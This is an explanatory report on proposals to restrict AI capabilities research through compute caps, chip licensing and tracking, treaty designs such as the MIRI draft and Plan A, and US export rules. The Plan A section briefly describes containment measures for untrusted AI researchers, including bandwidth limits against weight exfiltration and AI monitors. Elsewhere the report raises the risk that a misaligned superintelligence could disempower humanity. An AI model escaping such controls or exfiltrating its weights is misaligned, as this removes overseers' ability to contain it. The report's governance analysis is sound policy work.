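# Restricting AI capabilities research through chip controls, signed software and research bans, and whether such regimes could last

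## What would it mean to restrict AI capabilities research, and what would make the restriction stable?

Capabilities research makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computing. Some researchers want governments to slow or stop it through laws and treaties. Governments would license powerful chips, let those chips run only approved software, cap the size of the largest training projects and forbid some research outright. No such regime exists, but parts of one do. Governments restrict exports of advanced chips, some consumer devices run only approved software, and arms-control treaties provide for inspections. Most proposals aim to prevent or delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

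### The inputs to AI progress

A modern AI system consists largely of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers automatically and repeatedly until the system performs well on a large set of examples. The system's capabilities depend on compute (the processing power a developer uses), algorithms (the methods for training and running the system) and data (the examples). Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, a summary of an international expert assessment, attributes the rapid advances of recent years to growth in all three.

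Compute, algorithms and data partly substitute for one another. A developer can get a better system by improving the algorithm on a fixed stock of chips, or by running more chips for longer with the same algorithm. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, conclude that limiting only compute or only algorithms would let capabilities improve through the other, so their draft treaty restricts both. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. They also expect systems trained at their proposed compute limit to become more capable as data and algorithms improve.

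Compute also feeds the search for better algorithms, since researchers need chips to run experiments. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writes this down as a simple model in which

pace of progress = research productivity × (compute spent on research)^½.

Because the exponent is one half, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, and taking away three quarters of a laboratory's research compute would halve its pace. Research productivity also rises with the capability of the AI systems that help do the research, tenfold over the range Gan considers. He assumed these values and did not measure them, but they show why a compute limit slows algorithmic work without ending it.

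Compute is the easiest of the three to control because it is physical, whereas algorithms spread through papers, code and people's knowledge. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, only a few firms can make leading AI chips, each of which costs around $30,000 and draws about as much power as an average American home.

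### Measuring compute, and the difference between training and running

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that it takes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. It also finds that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

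For a sense of scale, take a home computer that performs 10^12 operations a second. Running without a break for a year, it would complete about 3×10^19. At that speed the Grok 4 run would take some 16 million years. A machine with a graphics card a hundred times faster would still need about 160,000. (This is rough arithmetic with assumed speeds, and it ignores memory, which would stop either machine much sooner.)

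FLOP measures the amount of computation in a job. To measure the hardware available for jobs, analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip first sold in 2022. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 runs at about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world's stock has passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of a single product family, the TPUs that Broadcom supplies, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

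Running a finished AI system (inference) takes far less hardware than training it. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, writes Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *The Closing Window* (2026). To stop dangerous training, inspectors therefore have to find large clusters, which are conspicuous, but to stop people from using a dangerous model that already exists, they have to find small clusters and every copy of the model. The weights of the largest openly published models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a model is gone. Barnett infers that a restriction has to take effect before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous system.

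However, the line between training and running a model is less clear than it was. "Reasoning" models give better answers when they run for longer, so some capability now comes from compute that a limit on training does not cover.

### Pause, cap, licence and ban

Writers on this subject often use "pause" for every kind of restriction. The differences matter, mostly because of how each one ends:

- A pause stops an activity for a time, with the intention of resuming. In Plan A, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project recommends, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040.
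- A cap permits an activity up to a set size. It can be fixed, or it can move: in Plan A's early years both countries raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate.
- A licence permits an activity only to those who have approval, usually on conditions such as inspection.
- A ban forbids an activity with no end date, though it may carry conditions for lifting. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a call in October 2025 for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

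Actual proposals combine different kinds of restriction. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys eight proposals and sorts their numerical limits into strict thresholds, above which an activity is illegal, and regulated thresholds, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Scher and colleagues use both. They would leave activity below the lower threshold unrestricted, license training between the two thresholds, and prohibit training above the upper one. They would also ban some research.

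Barnett argues that a government needs largely the same ability to monitor chips whether it wants to halt AI development completely, slow it, or steer it towards safer methods. He makes an exception for governments that accept much weaker assurance, such as those that rely on lawsuits after the fact.

### The main reasons for and against

Proponents mainly fear that companies will build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe. An AI system's goals come from training, and nobody can yet read them from the weights or set them directly. A system with the wrong goals and abilities far beyond ours might permanently disempower humanity. Scher and colleagues regard this as worse than other AI disasters because humanity could not recover from it. Competition keeps developers and countries from stopping alone. On this view, delaying superintelligence would give society "more time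 to solve the various problems that it represents", as Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, put it in Axios' *First look* (2026).

Opponents mainly object that restriction would forgo large benefits and concentrate power. More capable AI might cure diseases, raise incomes and reduce other dangers such as pandemics, and delay would postpone those gains. Even Scott Alexander, a blogger who supports a slowdown, calls preventing technological progress "historically one of the worst possible bets" in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). A state that can locate every AI chip, approve every large training run and track researchers also has tools useful for repression. Scher and colleagues list the risk of authoritarianism among the drawbacks of their proposed treaty, though they think the risk is greater in an uncontrolled race.

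### Three senses of stability

Whether such a regime would last is a separate question from whether it would be desirable. "Last" can mean three things here, and a regime might achieve only one or two of them.

Stability against cheating means that no party expects to gain by breaking the rules, secretly or openly. It fails if, for example, a government hides a few data centres from inspectors and trains a forbidden system in them. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of a world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents would be 225,000, more than Barnett's figure for training a leading model, though no one country would hold them all. Safety depends on the absolute number of hidden chips and how long their owner would need to do something dangerous with them, which Plan A puts at over a decade.

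Stability against technical change means that the limits keep working as chips and methods improve. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above a certain number of FLOP, and researchers then find a way to train an equally dangerous system with a hundredth of the compute. The limit would no longer protect anyone, even if everyone obeyed it. Governments could lower it, but each reduction would mean inspecting more and smaller clusters. Alexander thinks mutual verification becomes impossible once ordinary academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, since anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines.

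A regime is stable against political change if governments keep supporting it and the people who run it do not use it for other purposes. Alexander's example of lost support is New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. A regime can also survive but change purpose, for example if a ministry uses its register of AI researchers to watch dissidents.

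Some of these failures are easier to reverse than others. Barnett classes a refusal to accept international inspection as reversible, since governments can change their minds, but classes continued algorithmic progress and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. So governments could in principle restore a regime that collapses politically, but only if algorithms have not advanced too far in the meantime. The failures also make one another worse. Untracked chips, for instance, do more harm as algorithms improve, because each chip can then accomplish more.

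### Why duration matters

Proposals differ in how long the restrictions would last. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, governments delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce risk substantially but might also be too short, and they want a treaty that could run for decades if the safety problem turns out to be hard. The Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition has no end date.

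A rule that holds for three years may well fail over thirty. For example, a regime with a 5% chance of political collapse each year has an 86% chance of surviving three years but only a 21% chance of surviving thirty. Technical change can be a bigger threat, because it compounds. If researchers kept cutting the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, a historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite, then after about fifteen years the home computer described above could match the Grok 4 run with a year of computing. Much of the dispute is about whether that rate would continue under a restriction.

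Gan's model shows how time could also make a pause less stable against cheating. A leading country and a follower six months behind it both agree to stop advancing. If the follower secretly resumes right away, it needs 12 months to catch up because it can no longer copy new discoveries from the leader, and the leader has that long to notice and respond. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause (doubling every six months, in his example), so a secret project started later would move faster. One started at month 24 would catch up in 5.74 months. As the warning time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, and at about month 18.9 that monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to the two countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start.

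I don't read 18.9 months as a forecast, and neither does Gan, who assumed the national payoffs and calls the calibration illustrative. The mechanism is more credible than the number. It also depends on the supply of chips, so a regime that limited chip production as well as training would slow it. Chips that accumulate without being used for research are one form of overhang, which is unused potential that could cause a sudden jump in capability if the restriction ended.

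Alexander concludes that a deal should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, because one that needed fifty years would probably collapse first. Scher and colleagues reply in effect that nobody knows how long the safety work will take, so governments should prepare for a long halt even if a shorter one proves enough. The length of the halt affects what a regime must include. Barnett expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research as well as on chips.

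## Which regimes have been proposed?

The two most detailed designs differ on whether AI should keep advancing while a restriction is in force. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want a halt that could last for decades. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let AI advance up to a limit that rises over time, and it ends with superintelligence in 2040. Other proposals fall between the two or cover only part of a regime.

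### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. A shorter version by Scher and colleagues appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. The draft sorts training runs by size:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
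- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without telling the authorities.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of an existing model. Without it, a developer could take an openly published model that passed the main limit and keep improving it. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP. Many of these are public and nobody can withdraw them, but inspectors can still look for the clusters that large modifications would need.

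Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the ban allows, and training DeepSeek-R1, an openly published Chinese model, took about four times the limit. People could keep using the models that existed when the agreement took effect, including the most capable ones, but nobody could lawfully train successors on the same scale.

The remaining danger therefore depends on when governments sign. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Negotiators would have to reassess this for the models available at signing. If those models could do serious AI research, inspectors would have to monitor what people used them for, which the draft describes as much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new model.

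The figure of 10^24 FLOP is a cautious guess. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the number of operations, which can be calculated in advance. They chose a level they thought would be safe for models trained with mid-2025 methods, with some margin for better methods. The margin is not large, because if efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would after two years match a 2025 run of 9×10^24 FLOP, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 took.

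The rule on clusters follows from the limits on training. Any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore do small experiments, but a forbidden run would be very slow. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, and one of 100,000 in under three hours. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule would affect many academics but hardly any hobbyists.

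For a run in the middle band, the developer must submit the training code and a FLOP estimate, and give officials supervised access to the data. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. A French university that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need an American and a Chinese signature. The university could use only methods on an approved list, and officials could stop the run partway if the model's abilities worried them. The draft allows exceptions, even above the ban's threshold, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

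The agreement also restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the rules harder to verify. This includes research on more efficient training methods, ways to spread training over many small sites, and better AI chips. A technical body would classify each kind of restricted research as either banned or controlled, where "controlled" means open to the body's review.

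Scher and colleagues thought these measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them at the time of writing, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

#### Who runs it

An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, governs the agreement and makes all its decisions by consensus. Under the Council, the Coalition Technical Body keeps the definitions current, tracks chips and reviews research. Its director-general can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

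Requiring consensus would protect against short-term pressure to relax the rules, as Scher and colleagues say, but it would also make the rules hard to tighten. Suppose researchers find a method that makes 10^24 FLOP dangerous. The director-general can lower the limit, but if one of the two governments objects to the cost, the old limit returns a month later. Because the limits have to fall as methods improve, a deadlock in the Council would loosen the regime.

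The Council must also approve, by consensus, any challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. Read literally, the draft therefore lets the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which both countries are expected to use under the agreement anyway.

#### How it begins and ends

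Governments could adopt all of this in stages. Scher and colleagues sketch six, which they call a hypothetical path and not a recommendation. First, the two countries issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and they start tracking chips at home. Second, they set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other of large training runs. Third, they negotiate limits and test verification methods together. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth stage. The fifth stage is the safety work, and the sixth, eventually, is the careful creation of superintelligence.

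Countries have usually adopted arms control gradually, but that approach is hard to reconcile with the argument for acting soon. With every year spent on declarations and pilot projects, there are more chips to find, and the models that would be exempt get better.

The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, has a years-long record of success. They would also want an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. They leave the details open, and the agreement's article on duration sets no test for lifting the restrictions. In practice, the restrictions would end when the United States and China both agreed to amend them,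 or when one withdrew. A country can leave with twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large clusters.

### The same limits under a world agency

The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a closely related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It sets the same FLOP limits and 16-chip rule but gives power to different people.

An International Superintelligence Agency would answer to a conference of all member states, each with one vote. Its executive council would have 15 seats, with five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for countries elected for two-year terms. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and no member would have a veto. Since ten members make a quorum, six votes could be enough to raise or lower a training limit over American and Chinese objections.

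That avoids deadlock but makes it harder to get the consent of the two countries with the most to give up, because they would be handing control of their AI industries to a body that could outvote them. The annotations acknowledge that a more centralised treaty needs more trust and mention a bilateral deal as an alternative.

The proposals also differ in smaller ways. The agency would let a run in the middle band go ahead if officials have not replied within 30 days, although they could extend the deadline. It would keep information about lawful runs to itself, whereas MIRI's technical body would have to pass everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments. The book's draft restricts any improvement to the methods behind leading models, in capability or efficiency, and any work on kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November agreement narrows this to work that materially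 advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification. A narrower rule stops fewer harmless projects but leaves more room for dispute over which work it covers.

### Earlier and partial proposals

In 2023, before either draft, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty whose main provision was a global compute cap, which would ban developing AI with more than an agreed amount of computing. It called for later negotiations on an agency to enforce the cap, so it left open many of the questions the MIRI draft addresses.

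In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes capping training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit and about twice the compute used to train Grok 4. He would also limit finished systems to 10^20 operations a second, because reasoning models gain ability from computation at run time, which a training cap doesn't restrict. Aguirre wants to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but would allow powerful tools that lack one of the three.

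Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues described a "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). It combines FLOP limits built into chips, tracking of chips and components through the supply chain, and legal measures such as production caps and export controls. The proposal is closer to a set of tools than to a treaty, and governments could use the tools with almost any of the limits above.

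### Plan A and its variants

Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* describes a regime in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both can audit. He thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. Existing companies, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, keep training and selling AI from these sites. Other countries eventually join with little real say, in exchange for access to the AI systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

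While AI capabilities are paused at the level of top human experts, the two countries put huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment. They don't assume that the systems are trustworthy, so they limit network capacity enough that copying a model's weights out of a data centre would take decades. Guards search people entering and leaving for storage devices, and AIs from rival companies and countries monitor everything the systems do. Alexander says none of this would contain a superintelligence.

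In the scenario, if everyone is very certain around 2040 that alignment has succeeded, governments give AI systems the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons but keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, though Alexander considers that timing a storytelling choice. Once trustworthy AIs are guarding against war and cheating, he would be willing to wait until 2100 for superintelligence if they advised it.

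Plan A lets compute grow but holds back algorithms, so most of its progress comes from more chips. Under a variant called Plan A*, governments would instead heavily restrict the supply of chips and accept that algorithms will keep improving, though more slowly. Its main advocate thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances.

The AI Futures Project also outlines Plan S, a halt intended to last more than 25 years. Its scenario for Plan S is much less detailed than Plan A's and leaves the ending open, but the project considers Plan S a serious option that might be better than Plan A.

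| Design | What it limits | At what level | Who decides | How long it lasts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training, chip clusters and research | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, approval from 10^22, no unmonitored cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | United States and China, by consensus | No end date, possibly decades | Both agree to lift it, or one withdraws |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | The same, with wider limits on research | The same | Council of 15, mostly by majority | As long as necessary | The council can vote to raise the limits |
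| Plan A | AI capability and algorithms, while compute grows in audited data centres | A rising ceiling, then a pause at top human experts | United States and China jointly | About a decade, to 2040 | Handover to aligned AI, then superintelligence |
| Plan A* | Mainly the supply of chips | Heavy restriction, no single figure | United States and China jointly | 15 to 30 years, its advocate hopes | Better algorithms overtake the limit, unless safety work finishes first |
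| Plan S | AI development as a whole | Halt | Governments, by agreement | More than 25 years | Left open |

### Halt or slow down

MIRI's agreement is meant to stop progress before any AI can automate AI research, whereas Plan A calls for building AIs that can and depends on their help. Most of the other differences between the two follow from this one.

Alexander argues for continuing partly because he expects a long halt to break down, as described earlier. He adds that AI might reduce other dangers, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Each extra year of preparation lowers the risk from AI but leaves people exposed to those other dangers for longer. He argues that the two risks balance at some point, after which further delay does more harm than good. He puts that point decades away, so his argument counts more against an indefinite halt than against a long one.

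Scher and colleagues doubt that AI can do the safety work. The first human-level systems may not be clever enough to solve alignment quickly, and cleverer ones are more dangerous to build. The plan also requires that those systems either share our goals or do useful work under safeguards when they don't. They think neither is likely, and that it would be hard to justify confidence in either. They don't claim that the approach is bound to fail, but they call it a gamble that nobody should take with these stakes.

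A ceiling on capability is also hard to enforce in advance. Inspectors can count the FLOP in a planned run, but nobody can know exactly how capable a system is until it has been trained. By then, a system that overshoots the ceiling already exists. Raising the ceiling in small steps would reduce this risk, and so would securing the data centre as if every new system might overshoot. Officials can apply a FLOP limit in advance, but the capabilities it permits change every year.

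### Restrict compute or restrict algorithms

A simple formula shows what is at stake:

effective compute = FLOP used × efficiency of the algorithm.

Effective compute is the amount of computing a developer would have needed to get the same result with the methods of some fixed year. It has recently grown roughly fifteenfold a year, with the FLOP in leading training runs growing roughly fivefold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. At these rates, freezing only algorithms would still let effective compute rise fivefold a year, and freezing only the size of training runs would let it rise threefold, so neither policy would come close to halting growth.

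Under Plan A*, scarce chips are also supposed to slow the search for better algorithms. If a dangerous system needs a thousand times the effective compute that a cap allows, algorithms improving threefold a year would close that gap in about six years. For the gap to last 15 years, progress would have to fall to about 1.6-fold a year, and for 30 years to about 1.26-fold. If Gan's square-root rule applies to this rate, researchers would have to lose some 82% of their compute to get 15 years and 96% to get 30. The thousandfold gap is an assumption, and help from AI systems would make research faster than this. Still, the example suggests that a mild limit on chips would not delay such a system by decades, and that Plan A* would have to cut researchers' supply drastically.

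The best argument for restricting algorithm research is that a better algorithm helps everyone who learns of it, including owners of chips that inspectors missed, whereas an extra chip in an audited data centre helps only people the auditors are watching. Better algorithms also mean that inspectors have to find smaller clusters. If 16 H100-equivalents is the right limit today and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, keeping the same protection after five years would mean lowering the limit below the capacity of most home computers, going by MIRI's estimate that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as a home computer.

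However, growing the stock of chips makes failure worse. If the deal collapsed, both countries would own far more hardware than when they signed it. A sudden discovery would also have a bigger effect. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by an estimated factor of 7.2, which is about two years of ordinary progress at once. With a hundred times today's chips, a similar advance could push the largest permitted systems well past the ceiling before officials understood it. Under Plan A*, there would be much less hardware to apply the same discovery to.

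Algorithms are also harder to inspect than chips, so if a regime relies mainly on restricting algorithmic progress, its most important rule is the hardest to check. A regime that restricts only chips will eventually stop working as algorithms improve. A restriction meant to last more than a few years therefore seems to need limits on both, as MIRI proposes, even if a government cares more about one than the other.

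### Publish research or lock it up

Plan A would have companies publish their research ideas. Outside scientists could then check claims that a system is safe, and neither the United States nor China would have to guess what the other had discovered. If the United States kept its methods secret from China, China would have a reason to spend more on its own research.

The argument for secrecy is that published ideas speed up every developer. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their models on it. A government that wants to slow the field down might therefore restrict advanced work to people with security clearances, and let foreign officials observe the work so that the secrecy doesn't look like preparation for a race.

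The MIRI agreement would forbid people to publish, teach or fund banned research, but it also requires the technical body to pass its information to the American and Chinese governments, including what it learns from reviewing controlled research. This arrangement would work poorly for the most important discovery, a way to build superintelligence with very few chips. If a laboratory published such a method, anyone might use it. Secrecy would keep it from companies and smaller states, but the two governments best placed to use it could each run it on hidden machines, and neither could be sure that the other had not. This is a reason to try to prevent the discovery.

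### Keep existing chips or remove them

All the detailed designs above keep at least some AI chips running. A more drastic option is to destroy the existing stock and dismantle the factories that make more.

This would greatly lengthen breakout time, the time a country needs to build a forbidden system after deciding to break the rules. A government that expelled its inspectors while holding 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed MIRI's training limit the same day. Building superintelligence would take longer, perhaps much longer, but the government would already have the hardware. According to Scher and colleagues, a country that had to rebuild the whole supply chain might need a decade or more, and other countries would see it happening.

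They would nevertheless keep the chips. Destroying them would end most of the useful work that existing AI does, and they think inspectors can monitor chips well enough to make destruction unnecessary. The right to own AI chips under supervision is also one of the main things the agreement can offer a hesitant country. And the longer breakout time gained by destroying chips would last only as long as algorithms did not improve, since a good enough method would run on ordinary computers.

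Governments could also choose something in between, such as ending AI chip production and letting existing chips wear out, which typically takes a few years. Scher and colleagues suggest this in case monitoring the factories or preventing smuggling proves infeasible. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or require chips to obtain regular permission from several governments to keep working. They could also place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if an owner left the agreement. Such measures would reduce what a country gains by leaving, but each gives a foreign government power over machines that much of the economy may depend on.

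Whether to remove the chips or keep them under inspection depends mainly on how far governments trust inspection and how long they mean to wait. Plan A cannot remove the chips because it needs them to run its human-level AI researchers. A halt of several decades needs them much less, and it gives the owners of any remaining chips many more years to change their minds about complying.

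## How could powerful chips be licensed and tracked?

All the designs above depend on governments knowing which chips matter and where they are. A licensing law needs a definition of a controlled chip and a register of each chip's path from the factory to its owner. The United States has a detailed definition and the beginnings of a register, because since October 2022 it has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China. These controls are meant to hold back a rival and don't limit how many chips American companies can buy at home, but a worldwide regime would face many of the same practical problems.

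### Defining a powerful chip

The most direct measure is processing performance. US export rules use a score called total processing performance (TPP). Its definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) amounts to

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation.

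The Bureau, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, scores a chip by multiplying its theoretical peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of those operations. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. It runs at half that speed with 16-bit numbers and gets the same score, so a seller can't lower the score by quoting the speed in a different format.

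The strictest US category starts at a TPP of 4,800. With that limit alone, companies could sell several small chips in place of a large one. The category therefore also includes chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if they have at least 5.92 points of TPP per square millimetre. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 is included if it measures about 270 square millimetres or less.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, matters most for running finished models, because processors often wait for data during this work. Nvidia designed its H20 for Chinese customers to stay under the performance limits. It has about 15% of the H100's TPP but almost a fifth more memory bandwidth. A rule based only on TPP would treat the H20 as a weak chip, although it is good at running reasoning models. The United States also controls high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside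 an AI processor. The limit is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*.

Thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly during training, and slow links between them leave them idle. The first US rule, in 2022, covered only chips with both high performance and fast links. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower links and the same processing speed. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models almost as well as controlled ones, and it changed the thresholds so that link speed no longer decides whether a chip is controlled. Developers can partly make up for slow links with software that sends less data between chips, so link speed is a poor measure to rely on alone.

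Price is the easiest measure for a customs officer to use. A data-centre AI chip costs around $30,000, while Nvidia launched the RTX 4090, then its best gaming card, at $1,599. But prices reflect scarcity as well as performance. Used chips sell for less even though they are just as fast, a seller can hide part of the price in a service contract, and a company that designs chips for its own data centres may have no sale price to report. Price works better as a warning sign, and the Bureau's vetting questions for foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, include whether anyone seems to be overpaying.

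The remaining measure is the number of transistors, the microscopic switches that make up a chip. A foundry can estimate this without knowing what the chip is for, by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors its manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process fits 100 million, a chip of 250 square millimetres has at most about 25 billion. The true number may be much lower, so in close cases the foundry can count from the design file instead. The measure's weakness is that it doesn't account for what the transistors do.

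### What a transistor threshold would catch by mistake

Five well-known chips show how serious that weakness is. The transistor counts are the makers' published figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also gives the H100's count as 80 billion. The TPP scores are rough calculations from published speeds.

| Chip | Main use | Transistors | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A17 Pro | Phone | 19 billion | about 300 |
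| Apple M2 Ultra | Desktop workstation | 134 billion | about 1,000 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | Gaming card | 76 billion | about 5,300 |
| Nvidia A100 | Data-centre AI | 54 billion | about 5,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | Data-centre AI | 80 billion | about 15,800 |

No transistor threshold separates the two AI chips from the other three, because Apple's workstation chip uses most of its transistors for things other than the arithmetic AI needs. A threshold of 50 billion would catch both AI chips, but also the workstation chip and the gaming card. Raising it to 78 billion would spare the gaming card but miss the A100. A threshold of 100 billion would catch only the workstation chip.

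A TPP limit easily exempts the workstation. However, the gaming card scores slightly higher than the A100, so TPP can't separate those two either. The gaming card has no high-bandwidth memory and no fast links to other cards, so a rule that also covered memory would work better. US rules instead depend on whether a chip is designed or marketed for data centres, and consumer cards with a TPP above 4,800 may qualify for a licensing exception. This spares gamers, but a determined buyer could install large numbers of gaming cards in a warehouse.

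Processing performance, with memory as a second test, therefore seems the best way to define a powerful chip in law. Transistor count is more useful for flagging chips at the foundry, which is how the United States uses it.

### The US foundry rule of January 2025

A foundry often can't tell how fast a customer's chip will be. The customer may lie, the contract may forbid the foundry from analysing the design, and performance is hard to work out from a design file. Earlier guidance told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but the Bureau found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a chip just under the threshold and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

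The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging companies, which mount finished chips in their casings and connect them to memory, must presume that a chip is controlled if it comes from a "16/14 nanometre" manufacturing process or a more advanced one. They then need a licence to ship it unless they can rebut the presumption in one of these ways:

- A designer that the US government has approved or authorised states that the chip's performance is below the limits.
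- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and states that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company makes the same statement about the transistor count.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029, with no figure given for 2028. The count covers everything in the finished package, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting a design into several small pieces.

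This rule causes little trouble for Apple's workstation chip, because Apple is one of 33 designers on the original approved list and a foundry can accept its statement about performance. An unknown company with a 35-billion-transistor chip for cars would have to obtain approved or authorised status, or its foundry would need a licence. The Bureau expected only 375 extra licence applications a year. Wrongly flagging a chip does much less harm if it leads to a few questions than if it leads to a ban.

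The transistor limits rise because ordinary chips keep gaining transistors, but a regime meant to hold back AI would have to lower its limit as algorithms improve. If both trends continue, the regime will eventually have to license ordinary devices or leave some dangerous hardware unlicensed.

The rule is still in force, with amendments. Authorised designers are companies from Taiwan or certain allied countries that agree to have their foundry report on them. They originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for full approval, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December. A broader rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened the requirements for foundries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised,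 so those without full approval face immediate disruption. The new rule doesn't change the technical parameters of controlled chips, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

### Following a chip through the supply chain

A register would be easiest to run at the early steps of production, where very few companies operate. *How to Catch a GPU* identifies the main bottlenecks as lithography, advanced foundries, memory and packaging. A registry could record something different at each step:

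| Step | Who controls it | What a registry could record |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon | ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) type | Each machine's location, servicing and resale |
| Foundries | TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips | Silicon wafers started, chips per wafer and the share that work |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory stacks sold, and to whom |
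| Advanced packaging | TSMC dominates, with no rival of similar scale | Chips and memory received, and an identity for each finished processor |
| Servers | Many assemblers, including Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro | Which processors are in which machine, and who bought it |
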